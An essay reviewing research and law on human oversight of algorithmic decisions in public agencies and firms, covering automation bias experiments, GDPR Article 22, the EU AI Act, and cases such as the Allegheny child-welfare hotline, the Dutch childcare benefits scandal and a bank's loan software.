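Much of the research on automation bias uses people who don't do the job in question. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) complain that researchers test too few systems on their intended users. They also found that studies of experts have produced conflicting results on whether experts show automation bias at all.

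*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0 per cent of the time and the cadets 3.9 per cent. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimated rates of about 18 and 8 per cent.

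The researchers also counted both groups as rejecting correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials in the calculation is close to the number of all easy trials with AI advice, which suggests that it includes trials where people's first answer already agreed with the AI, so they had nothing to change.

The cadets' advantage may not come from military training. They got 77 per cent of the practice trials right, against 52 per cent for the public, so they had less reason to defer to the adviser. Their advantage remained, though, when the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The public also took the survey in 2022, whereas the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. It is more telling that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while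 the description made almost no difference to the public.

The pathologists with more years in the job also relied less on the AI. Studies of lay people therefore probably do overstate how often a qualified person will follow a wrong answer that she can check.

The cadets' results may understate what happens after months in the job, because they finished their survey in about 12 minutes, which is too short for anyone to get complacent. The aircraft advice was also wrong about half the time, whereas the reviewer at the benefits agency sees 24 correct debts for every wrong one. When nothing goes wrong for a long time, checking starts to feel pointless, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation errors with software that is consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varies.

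### Overseers of discriminatory software

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop software from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each choose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

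Some participants decided alone. Others had advice from either a "fair" AI, which had no access to gender or nationality, or a "generic" one, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but those who had it followed its advice just as often as others followed the fair AI's.

Neither AI had much influence on any single choice. Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, since most participants would have earned more by following the advice every time. Yet the advice changed who got chosen. Participants without an AI favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not remove participants'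 bias over nationality.

A weak influence can have this effect because it always pushes the same way. Suppose reviewers choose between a man and a woman 1,000 times, and would pick 500 of each if left alone. If software always recommended the man and changed their choice in 5 per cent of cases, they would pick 550 men and 450 women. They would have rejected its advice 450 times, and an auditor who looked only at the override rate would think they were keeping the software firmly in check.

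EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Several reasons came up in interviews with 13 of the participants: they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and had no feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

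An American experiment, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. In it, 528 people screened applicants for 16 occupations using simulated AI models that favoured some racial groups. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, a trade-press report on the research, bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test designed to detect unconscious associations. The test is cheap and may be worth using, but most of the bias remained.

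### Green's critique of oversight rules

The American researcher Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Many of them allow a government to use an algorithm for serious decisions as long as a person oversees it. Green objects that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. The requirement then makes a flawed system look safe, which helps an agency to adopt it. When something goes wrong, the overseer gets the blame instead of the agency or the supplier. Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, subject to public scrutiny.

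Some experimental evidence supports the idea that oversight reassures people more than it should. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which adding a person increased the uptake of automated decision-making and reduced its accuracy. The experiment concerned individuals' choices, and a ministry might behave differently. Robodebt is closer to Green's concern, because the government restored a manual step in 2017 but kept averaging people's earnings.

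One reply is that the evidence on overseers is less bleak than Green suggests. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites child welfare workers who corrected bad algorithmic advice. Sterz and colleagues cite other operators who caught errors. They also cite a method that gives people a more manageable task, in which the software produces a set of answers that contains the right one with, say, 95 per cent probability. The software decides when the set has one member, and a person chooses when it has several. On some tasks this has produced more accurate decisions. However, the 95 per cent is an average over cases like those used to calibrate the method. As with any system that refers only its uncertain cases to people, no person would see a wrong answer that was the only one in its set.

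Much of the disagreement disappears once both sides accept testing. The Parliament Magazine article argues that the law should require tests of oversight, partly because its authors found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* adds that overseers sometimes introduce errors into accurate or fair outputs, so tests must also include outputs that need no correction.

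Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its employees depend too much on AI. The benefits agency could slip two known errors a day into the reviewer's queue for 50 working days. If she caught 30 of the 100, her true detection rate would probably be between 20 and 40 per cent. The agency could then consider whether that rate was worth her salary, or whether she would catch more if her screen showed the dates of the work.

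*Better together*, an article on European AI law, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, which gives organisations reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. A claimant may want to explain her situation to somebody who can understand it, even if the figure doesn't change. That is a good argument for having a caseworker who talks to claimants, but not for having a reviewer they never meet.

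### When the law treats a decision as human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, with safeguards, when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it.

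Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives agencies an incentive to add a human reviewer. An agency can then argue that the article no longer applies, and the claimant may lose its safeguards without gaining a real review. European data protection authorities tried to close this gap with guidelines stating that token human involvement doesn't count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

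In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA declined to explain fully how it had calculated the score and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the credit agency would not have to.

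This test depends on what determined the outcome, so it is close to a test of who had real authority. A reviewer who approves 200 debts a day draws strongly on the software's figure by any ordinary standard. But SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, so it is less certain how the judgment applies to an agency that both calculates a figure and acts on it.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, replaced Article 22 in British law. A decision is now solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Organisations may generally make solely automated decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The new wording makes it harder to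 pass off a rubber stamp as a human decision, but organisations also face milder consequences than before if they admit that a decision is automated.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is a weaker requirement than being able to resist it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Neither article limits the number of cases per day, so whether overseers get enough time for each case will depend largely on whether regulators and courts treat time as part of that support.

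High-risk uses include AI that public bodies use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the Act may not cover some simple but very harmful software. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so a European version of Robodebt's averaging formula would probably fall outside Article 14. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers automated processing of any kind.

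### Who takes the blame

An organisation can give a reviewer very little control and still hold her responsible for the result. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a moral crumple zone in a 2019 paper. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the reviewer absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

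One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and coolant escaped, but the operators had a control room light that seemed to show the valve was closed. The light only showed that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had made mistakes, but partly because the information they had in the control room was misleading.

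Operators can also be at fault, so the idea needs a test to tell a scapegoat from a careless employee. The conditions for effective oversight provide one, because Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, adequate knowledge and self-control. They warn against reading this as a legal definition, but it helps to assign responsibility for a shared decision. If the reviewer had the dates of the work on her screen and time to read them, it is fair to ask her why she approved the £150 debt. If the screen left the dates out, the question should go to whoever designed it. If she had only two minutes, it should go to whoever set the workload.

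The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between responsibility and accountability explains how such a mismatch arises. He used "responsibility" in an unusual sense, to mean absorbing uncertainty. Someone does this by drawing a conclusion from incomplete evidence and passing on only the conclusion, so that colleagues can act on it without going back to the evidence. Accountability is having to answer for mistakes. In most offices the two overlap. A caseworker who reports that a claimant owes £150, for example, can expect questions if she is wrong.

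Decision software separates the absorption of uncertainty from accountability for the decision. When the software turns an employer's record into a debt of £150, the reviewer is not shown the doubt about the dates. Nobody can discipline the software or make it apologise, so the reviewer is accountable for a judgement that she did not make and whose weak point she could not see.

Naming a more senior person to take the blame would be fairer to the reviewer, but the next reviewer would still see only a figure. The agency could instead have the software show the uncertainty with the figure, for example by stating that the claimant owes £150 only if she did all the work in the week she was paid. The reviewer would then know what to ask the employer, though she would still need 15 minutes to ask it.

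## Official discretion in public agencies that use algorithms

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among permitted actions in a particular case. A police officer uses it to let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a caseworker uses it to decide whether a vague phrase such as "available for work" fits the person in front of her. A reviewer who has fifteen minutes to ring a claimant's employer can help the claimant only if the rules let her act on what she hears. An official can also have discretion but be unable to use it well, as when a clerk has only one minute per case.

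### From the street to the system

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion. He argued in 1980 that their routines and decisions effectively become the policy, whatever the legislature intended. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Bovens and Zouridis describe how computers took that discretion away from officials in two Dutch services.

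One public agency awarded student grants. Its officials originally judged how gifted and how poor each applicant was, and they knew many of the students. They might estimate a shopkeeper's income from bad accounts, or give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in such detail that form processors could replace the officials. Ten years later, students were starting to enter their own data, and the agency needed fewer form processors too.

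Bovens and Zouridis distinguish three stages in this history.

| | Street level | Screen level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What software does | Stores records | Assesses cases | Runs the whole process |
| Officials' part in a case | Full | Partial | None, unless the citizen objects |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion under the law | Ample | Little | None for those who apply it |

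The other service collected traffic fines. Until 1990 a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge might each consider why a driver had been speeding. After that, cameras recorded the number plate and a computer sent the fine. Prosecutors had been able to reduce a fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this.

Somebody still has to turn the law into software, which means choosing what the law's vague terms mean and which records to link. The student-grant program, for example, used an interpretation of the travel-expense rules that the administrative court did not accept. Unlike one caseworker's mistake, a misreading like this affects every applicant until the agency changes the program.

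Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) updated the account in *Automated Discretion*. Computers made 77 per cent of decisions on Dutch child-benefit applications in 2014, and decided about 90 per cent of 11 million tax returns a year. That still left officials with more than a million returns, so "none" in the table describes the trend in these agencies more than their practice at the time. Software picked out those returns using rules about the risk of fraud, so officials could decide what to do about a suspicious return without having any say in which returns were treated as suspicious.

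Some discretion may also have become hidden. Zouridis and colleagues cite Dutch research which found that staff still had room to interpret cases, but that their managers could no longer see them doing it. An official who enters an applicant's circumstances in a form can pick the category that produces the result she wants.

The designers' choices can be just as hard to see. In both the child-benefit and the tax systems, programmers had added to the software for so many years that even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules. Some decisions could not be deleted even after an official had withdrawn them, so the only remedy was to attach a note that the record was wrong. Ministers and senior managers remained formally in charge of these systems.

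Denmark passed a law in 2018 on "digital-ready legislation", meaning legislation that suits automated administration. Plesner and colleagues found in *The double darkness* that so many people take part in drafting such legislation that responsibility is fragmented, and that these people seem reluctant to take responsibility for the political decisions involved. For the United States, Caputo (2026) proposes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that an agency should have to go through a new legal procedure if updating a model amounts to amending the rule it applies. The proposal treats the designers' discretion as lawmaking, which seems right, although agencies and courts would no doubt argue over which updates amount to amendments.

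### The case for less discretion and the case for more

The sewing rule is a good argument for using computers. So is the decision by the head of the grants department who saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. A program would not take such a chance observation into account. It is also faster, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies which found that decisions were legally sounder when expert systems fully supported them.

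Zouridis and colleagues conclude that the prejudices of individual officials no longer affect who gets benefits. That is true of officials who no longer handle cases, but the people who design the software have prejudices too. If programmers had put the sewing rule into the grants software, every woman would have received less. A written rule is easier to challenge than an official's habit, but only if people outside the agency can read it.

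The main argument for discretion is that people's circumstances differ in ways that lawmakers did not foresee. A speed camera records two drivers going 15 kilometres an hour over the limit in the same way, even if the speed limit sign had fallen down when one of them drove past. In *Digital discretion*, a review of earlier research, Busch and Henriksen (2018) suggest that moving discretion into software can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones.

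Both sides want the agency to treat like cases alike, but they disagree about who can tell which cases are alike. If lawmakers can list the relevant differences in advance, and the agency's records contain them, a fixed rule will usually do better than many officials judging cases separately. Traffic law could have listed a missing sign as an exception, for example, but the camera would not have recorded that the sign was missing.

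Officials can also use discretion to soften a bad rule. This helps the people whose files they handle, but it may keep the rule in place, because those people have no reason to complain. Exceptions tend to favour applicants who know how to ask. An agency could reduce both problems by recording each exception and the reason for it, and checking whether some groups get more exceptions than others. If officials keep making the same exception, managers have good reason to change the rule.

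### How design limits what officials can do

*The agency of algorithms* (Peeters, 2020) reviewed 63 publications and identified three features of a system's design that affect how much discretion officials can use. One is the level of automation, because officials cannot override software that carries out the whole process.

Officials' discretion also depends on whether the software decides or predicts. Agencies mostly automate decisions in routine work, which leaves officials little discretion. A prediction, such as the chance that a prisoner will reoffend, usually goes to a professional who can disregard it, but the statistical pattern behind it is harder to check. Officials may therefore have more freedom to reject a prediction than an automated decision, but less ability to assess it.

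The remaining feature is the number of organisations involved. In a chain, such as police and prosecutors, organisations pass data on in a set order and usually share definitions. In a network, many organisations reuse the same data without shared definitions or a way to report errors back. Peeters draws on a study of the Dutch civil registry. Other agencies relied completely on its data and had no incentive to check them. Suppose a municipality wrongly records that a woman has moved in with a partner. A benefits official may have discretion over her payments but not her address, so even if he restores the payments, the other agencies will still have the wrong address.

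Officials don't always use the discretion they have. They may misunderstand an output, for example by treating a high risk score as proof that someone is dangerous. They may also follow it because of automation bias, or because disagreeing takes more work and they would have to justify themselves. Professional commitments make some officials less willing to follow outputs. Canadian correctional workers sometimes overruled predictions because they preferred their own expertise, and child protection workers in New Zealand had reservations about using scores they could not explain to families.

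Peeters did the search in March 2020. Many of the examples come from policing and criminal justice, so they may be a poor guide to a benefits office. Officials can also override a prediction without improving on it, as restaurant inspectors and most of the bail judges did.

### Child-welfare screening in the United States

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to study whether officials resist predictions when they should. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Before August 2016, they relied on the call and the county's records. The county then added a model that gave most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chances that a child would end up in care or that someone would report the family again. If any child scored 18 or more for going into care, workers needed a supervisor's approval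 not to investigate.

For a time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate, which left 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

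Workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. More than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores then received services, compared with 15 per cent of the others, so the workers had probably noticed real signs of risk.

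Workers were less good at handling scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports shown with the supervisor requirement, and 57 per cent of those that should not have had it. Many families therefore got a visit after a wrong score. At lower scores, workers treated overestimated reports much like correctly scored ones.

The recalculated score is only a better prediction, and nobody knows what would have happened to the families the county did not visit. Among reports that should have required a supervisor's approval, workers investigated about the same proportion whatever score they saw, yet the overall investigation rate for these reports rose from 58 to 71 per cent after the launch. If the displayed score made no difference, something else must explain part of the rise. Perhaps workers looked harder at the records because of the launch.

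Those records are probably the main reason workers caught so many errors. They could open the original files, where a family's history was still correct, and they had learned to read them before the model existed. Workers who joined later may lack that skill. The model gave no explanation of its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the files.

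A statistical study like this can show that officials corrected a model, but not what it was like to work with one. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months at a Milwaukee agency that served about 1,300 children, attending 55 meetings and interviewing 20 people. Caseworkers there used four algorithms every day, for tasks such as judging how stable a foster placement would be and whether a child was at risk of sex trafficking.

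The researchers concluded that relying heavily on algorithms to support administrative processes can damage caseworkers' discretion. An algorithm can help caseworkers exercise judgement, but only if the agency's procedures fully support them in doing so. The researchers also objected to tools that count a family's deficits and ignore its strengths.

*Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (Saxena, 2023) summarises later work, including a two-year study of algorithms in a child-welfare agency. Caseworkers found one algorithm more useful than the others, but the agency's leaders had to invest heavily in changing how decisions were made around it. From an analysis of case notes, Saxena also concludes that risks and protections change over the life of a case, so a score from any single moment will be biased. If so, caseworkers need discretion to question a score when it is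 produced and to revisit its consequences months later.

None of these studies measured whether children ended up safer, but they agree that officials need other sources of information and an employer that lets them use those sources.

### Jobseekers in Austria, childcare benefits in the Netherlands

In the late 2010s Austria's public employment service developed a model to sort jobseekers into three groups. Those with at least a 66 per cent chance of working for three months of the next seven counted as having good prospects. Those with less than a 25 per cent chance of working for six months of the next two years counted as having poor ones. Everyone else went into a middle group, and the service planned to concentrate its more expensive help, such as training, on this group.

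Counsellors had previously made this judgement themselves, and they were still to make the final decision under the new system. But they would have started from the model's answer, and the service had already decided what each group should get. A jobseeker with a 24 per cent chance has almost the same prospects as one with 26 per cent, and a counsellor could move her up a group. But the counsellor could not decide whether people with poor prospects should get less training. Managers made that choice, and it probably mattered more to jobseekers than the accuracy of the scores.

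Critics objected that the model gave women lower scores than otherwise identical men. Its defenders replied that it described the labour market as it was. Both could be right, because even if the model predicted the effects of discrimination accurately, it would be unfair for an agency to use those predictions to ration help.

In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021. A court overturned the ban that December, and in 2023 a higher court set that ruling aside. Part of the dispute was whether counsellors would make the decisions themselves or mostly adopt the score, a question similar to the one in the SCHUFA case. There is no record of how counsellors would have behaved after years of national use.

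In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials manually reviewed the families that the tax authority's model had flagged. They did not know why the model had flagged a family, so they began each review with a suspicion they had no way to test.

They also applied a harsh rule under which the authority could reclaim a family's entire benefit if the parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. If a family received €10,000 and had to contribute €2,000, but could prove only €1,800, the authority could demand all €10,000, which is 50 times the shortfall. A proportionate penalty might have been a few hundred euros or a modest cut in the benefit. Under this rule, an official could ruin a family even after checking every receipt and getting the facts right.

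For years the authority maintained that the law gave it no choice, and the country's highest administrative court agreed. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the authority could set a proportionate amount. Officials therefore had more discretion than they or their managers had believed. The model made matters worse by selecting families unfairly. A better model would have spared some of them, but the families it selected would have faced the same rule.

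The Netherlands responded with a public register of algorithms and an algorithm watchdog inside the data protection authority. Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, used documents and interviews to examine the agencies that run other Dutch benefits. They found that the agencies face conflicting demands. The agencies must use algorithms to work efficiently while protecting people from them, and must serve citizens while pursuing fraud. The watchdog had no formal powers at the time of the analysis and relied on cooperation with other regulators. Segeren lists an address at the data protection authority, so this is partly an insider's view, though a critical one.

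### Envelopment at the Danish Business Authority

Officials who cannot inspect a model may still be able to control where it operates by restricting it to cases it can handle. This is called envelopment, a term from robotics. A robot's envelope is the space its arm can reach. Factories mark this space on the floor and keep people out, so the robot never has to recognise a person.

Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021), in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, studied envelopment at the Danish Business Authority. The authority registers companies and checks their annual accounts, of which it receives about 292,000 a year. The researchers interviewed its data scientists and caseworkers between 2018 and 2020 about eight projects. They used five types of envelope from earlier work by the philosopher Scott Robbins and found four in use.

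| Envelope | What it restricts | At the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The situations the model meets | A filter removes pictures that are not of documents |
| Training data | What the model learns from | Staff retrain models periodically, and no model learns on its own from new files |
| Input | The data the model receives | Staff rotate photographs of identity papers so that software can read them |
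| Output | What the model can do | A model estimates whether a document is signed, and a caseworker decides |
| Function | What people may use the model for | No discussion found, probably because the law already fixed each purpose |

The authority added the boundary filter after an outside evaluator gave the signature model a picture of a wooden toy animal and the model classified it as a signed document. The developers only had to keep such pictures from reaching the model, which they could do without working out what had gone wrong inside the neural network.

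Caseworkers at the Danish authority can change the threshold at which some models flag a filing. They can also mute a model whose results are no use to them, and the data scientists then take it down for every case and retrain it. By contrast, some Robodebt staff were not allowed to correct errors they could see even in a single file.

Retraining also brings in what caseworkers know about how businesses are changing. One caseworker recalled a wave of fraud among bakeries. Some departments wanted a model that would find identical cases, but by then the fraudsters had moved to other businesses, such as selling flowers or making computers.

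Nobody can explain in any useful way how the neural network detects signatures, but a caseworker doesn't need an explanation. If a company asks why the authority rejected its document, she can look at the page and see that nobody signed it. Most predictions are harder to check than this. Another of the eight projects concerned bankruptcy, and nobody can confirm from a company's accounts that it will fail next year, though the authority can limit the consequences of such a prediction.

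The head of the data science team told the researchers that, if a case went to court, the authority would legally have to present only the human decision. The team wanted to be able to explain the model's advice too. This requirement gives an agency the same reason to keep a token reviewer as Article 22 of the GDPR does.

The study is good evidence that officials can keep control of models they cannot inspect. It is weaker evidence that this control prevents mistakes, because the researchers did not compare error rates before and after or follow the effects over time. The authority also half funded one of the researchers, a doctoral student. The stakes were mostly lower than in child welfare, since a company can usually sign a rejected document and send it again. Asatiani and colleagues recommend looking hard for a model that people can understand before enveloping one they can't.

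### Which cases attract attention

The five main cases came to notice for very different reasons.

| | Allegheny hotline | Milwaukee child welfare | Austrian jobseekers | Dutch childcare benefits | Danish company filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided before | Hotline workers | Caseworkers | Counsellors | Tax officials | Caseworkers |
| Who decides with the algorithm | Hotline workers, with a supervisor for some high scores | Caseworkers, within agency procedures | Counsellors, starting from a score, as planned | Officials, on files the model selected | Caseworkers, who can mute a model |
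| What there is evidence about | Investigations and services | Daily practice | The model and the plans for it | Harm to families | Staff's accounts of the controls |
| What happened | Staff caught many scores that were too low | Usefulness depended on agency support | A regulator stopped the launch | Severe debts despite manual checks | Staff kept control, effect on errors unknown |
| Why the case is known | The county disclosed a fault | Researchers had long access | A legal dispute | A national scandal | Researchers wanted a capable agency |

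Scandals make algorithms look more dangerous than they are on average. Suppose 100 agencies each use one algorithm, and ten of the algorithms do serious harm. If inquiries and researchers examine eight of those ten and nine of the other 90, nearly half of the published cases will be harmful, even though only one in ten of the algorithms is.

Access has the opposite effect, because an agency that lets researchers in for two years is probably more confident about its work than one that refuses. De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that technical faults like Allegheny's are not uncommon, but that organisations rarely choose to be open about them. The county's openness may go with other habits, such as giving workers access to the original records, that made the fault less harmful than it would have been elsewhere. Systems with no reported faults could be working well or could have faults that nobody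 has noticed.

We cannot calculate from the cases how far these biases offset each other, but they matter less for questions about how something happens. The Dutch scandal is enough to prove that manual checks can coexist with severe harm, and Allegheny is enough to prove that officials can catch a model's mistakes, though we cannot tell from either case how often this happens.

To find out how often these systems cause serious problems, researchers need a list of systems that does not depend on complaints. According to Caputo, US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. The agencies were adopting AI while the government was cutting their expert staff, so there may be fewer people left who could correct its mistakes. If auditors drew 45 of the high-impact uses at random and found serious problems in nine, the true share would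 probably be between about 10 and 30 per cent. Researchers would learn more about the typical system from that wide range than from another scandal. The auditors would have to insist on seeing all 45, because agencies with something to hide would be the most likely to refuse.

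## How firms redistribute work, skill and authority around algorithms

Firms are freer than public agencies to change how they make decisions. A bank can hand loan approvals to software without waiting for a new law, and change the arrangement if it dislikes the results. Researchers who followed such changes found that work, skill and authority kept shifting long after the software was installed.

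### Auditing and altering at a maritime trade firm

*Augmenting the algorithm* (Grønsund and Aanestad, 2020) reports a two-year study of an organisation in international maritime trade that introduced an algorithm to support data analysis and prediction. The organisation rearranged its staff and software several times, created new roles, and assigned existing experts to improve the algorithm's accuracy, rather than simply replacing people.

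The resulting arrangement resembled a human in the loop and involved two kinds of work, auditing and altering. Auditing means establishing a ground truth (an answer people have good reason to trust) and comparing the algorithm's output with it. Altering means changing the algorithm or the way the organisation collects its data.

Suppose an algorithm estimates a port's monthly grain exports by counting ships and treating each one as fully loaded. During a drought, low water limits ships to 80 per cent of a full load, so a ship with room for 50,000 tonnes carries 40,000. The algorithm then overestimates exports by 25 per cent, although its output looks normal. An analyst who reads the loading documents for a sample of ships will find the discrepancy, and a colleague who knows the river can probably explain it. The firm can then change the algorithm, for instance by adding data on how deep each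 ship sits in the water.

The sample size limits how small a change the analyst can detect. If estimates for individual ships are typically off by 10 per cent in either direction, ten ships are enough to reveal a 25 per cent overestimate, but it takes about 45 to distinguish a 3 per cent drift from chance.

Grønsund and Aanestad consider this work strategically important because it supports organisational reflexivity, a firm's capacity to examine how it operates. This capacity lets the firm check that the algorithm still meets its requirements when circumstances change. An auditor brings in evidence from outside the software, unlike the clerk who has a minute per debt.

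One case cannot show whether the gain in accuracy was worth the experts' time. Ground truth is also easier to get in some businesses than in others. Somebody eventually weighs a grain cargo at port, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

### A bank whose consultants lost the decision

Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, studied a banking group with about 135,000 employees, which they call Main Finance. Its loan consultants used to decide on small private loans themselves and could ignore the recommendations of an outside supplier's software. In 2017 the supplier launched CleverLoan (a pseudonym), a version that decides whether to grant loans of up to $100,000 and on what terms, and consultants cannot overrule it.

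The researchers illustrate the change with a customer who wants $80,000 to renovate his house. His consultant has known him for years. Under the old process, she would have checked his documents, noticed an occasional overdraft and an unpaid loan elsewhere, and approved the application anyway. He would have received the money about a month after first asking. Now she types in his details and gets a rejection within minutes, along with a script for explaining it. Even if he offers to pay more interest, she has no power to accept.

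Before the bank introduced its lending software, CleverLoan, a consultant's approval of a loan could have been good judgement or a favour to a friend. Managers suspected too many favours and blamed high default rates on inconsistent, subjective assessments. After CleverLoan arrived, the bank made faster decisions, had fewer defaults and earned more from small loans. It also eased a shortage of consultants by moving staff from reception and service desks into the role. However, a bank can also reduce defaults by lending to fewer people, so a lower default rate alone does not show that the software chooses borrowers better.

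The researchers interviewed 39 consultants, 14 of the bank's managers and 11 people at the supplier. Experienced consultants had compared themselves to artists or community leaders, but many now felt like data entry assistants. The newcomers from the service desks liked the same job. One said that with the system deciding, "you can't actually make mistakes". That is true of the consultant's own mistakes, but the system can still make the wrong decision about a customer.

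Newcomers could end an argument by showing the customer the rejection on the screen, but some had trouble explaining it because they did not know how the software had calculated the score. Newcomers also liked that they could ask the supplier questions by live chat without admitting ignorance to colleagues. This probably gave experienced consultants fewer chances to pass on what they knew.

The experienced consultants looked for other ways to be useful. They sold more pensions and savings plans, and rang customers when the software showed they had applied for a loan elsewhere. Some also falsified data. One described changing a customer's time in Germany from one year to two, which could turn a rejection into an approval. The supplier monitored such changes and usually ignored a single offender, but responded when it found several in one branch.

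A falsified entry overrides the algorithm without leaving a usable record. If consultants could openly vouch for a customer, the bank could later compare these customers' repayments with everyone else's. CleverLoan learns from repayment histories, so when a consultant records a newcomer as a two-year resident and the newcomer repays, the loan counts as evidence in favour of longer residence. The false entry helps that customer but hides evidence that might have changed the rule for others.

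The consultants lost authority to the software's supplier as well as to the software. After 2015 the software detected that people who had recently moved to Germany defaulted more often, and it began refusing anyone who had lived there for less than six months. The supplier's management board had to approve that criterion. Only a few people at the supplier knew how the algorithms worked, and they did not share this with the bank's managers. Much of the authority over lending therefore left the bank, although the bank remained liable for losses if its consultants manipulated data.

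Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, observe that machine outputs can acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules, even when the system does not understand its role as a human would. At Main Finance, consultants must deliver CleverLoan's decision, and this rule gives the decision authority no matter how much a consultant doubts it.

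HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, describes credit decisions in which front-desk staff, risk analysts and outside agencies work with automated models. It considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. That conclusion needs evidence that staff can predict who will repay in those cases, which may be ambiguous to them too.

### Managers and talent software

Managers who keep the final say may still let software make the choice. *Exploring the Agency of Algorithmic Technology in Talent Management Decision‐Making* (2026) covers 11 companies that used the same supplier's software for decisions about staff, particularly high-potential employees. Some users thought the software's objectivity and standardisation improved decisions and made them easier to explain. Others felt it restricted managers' judgement and ignored circumstances that cannot be quantified.

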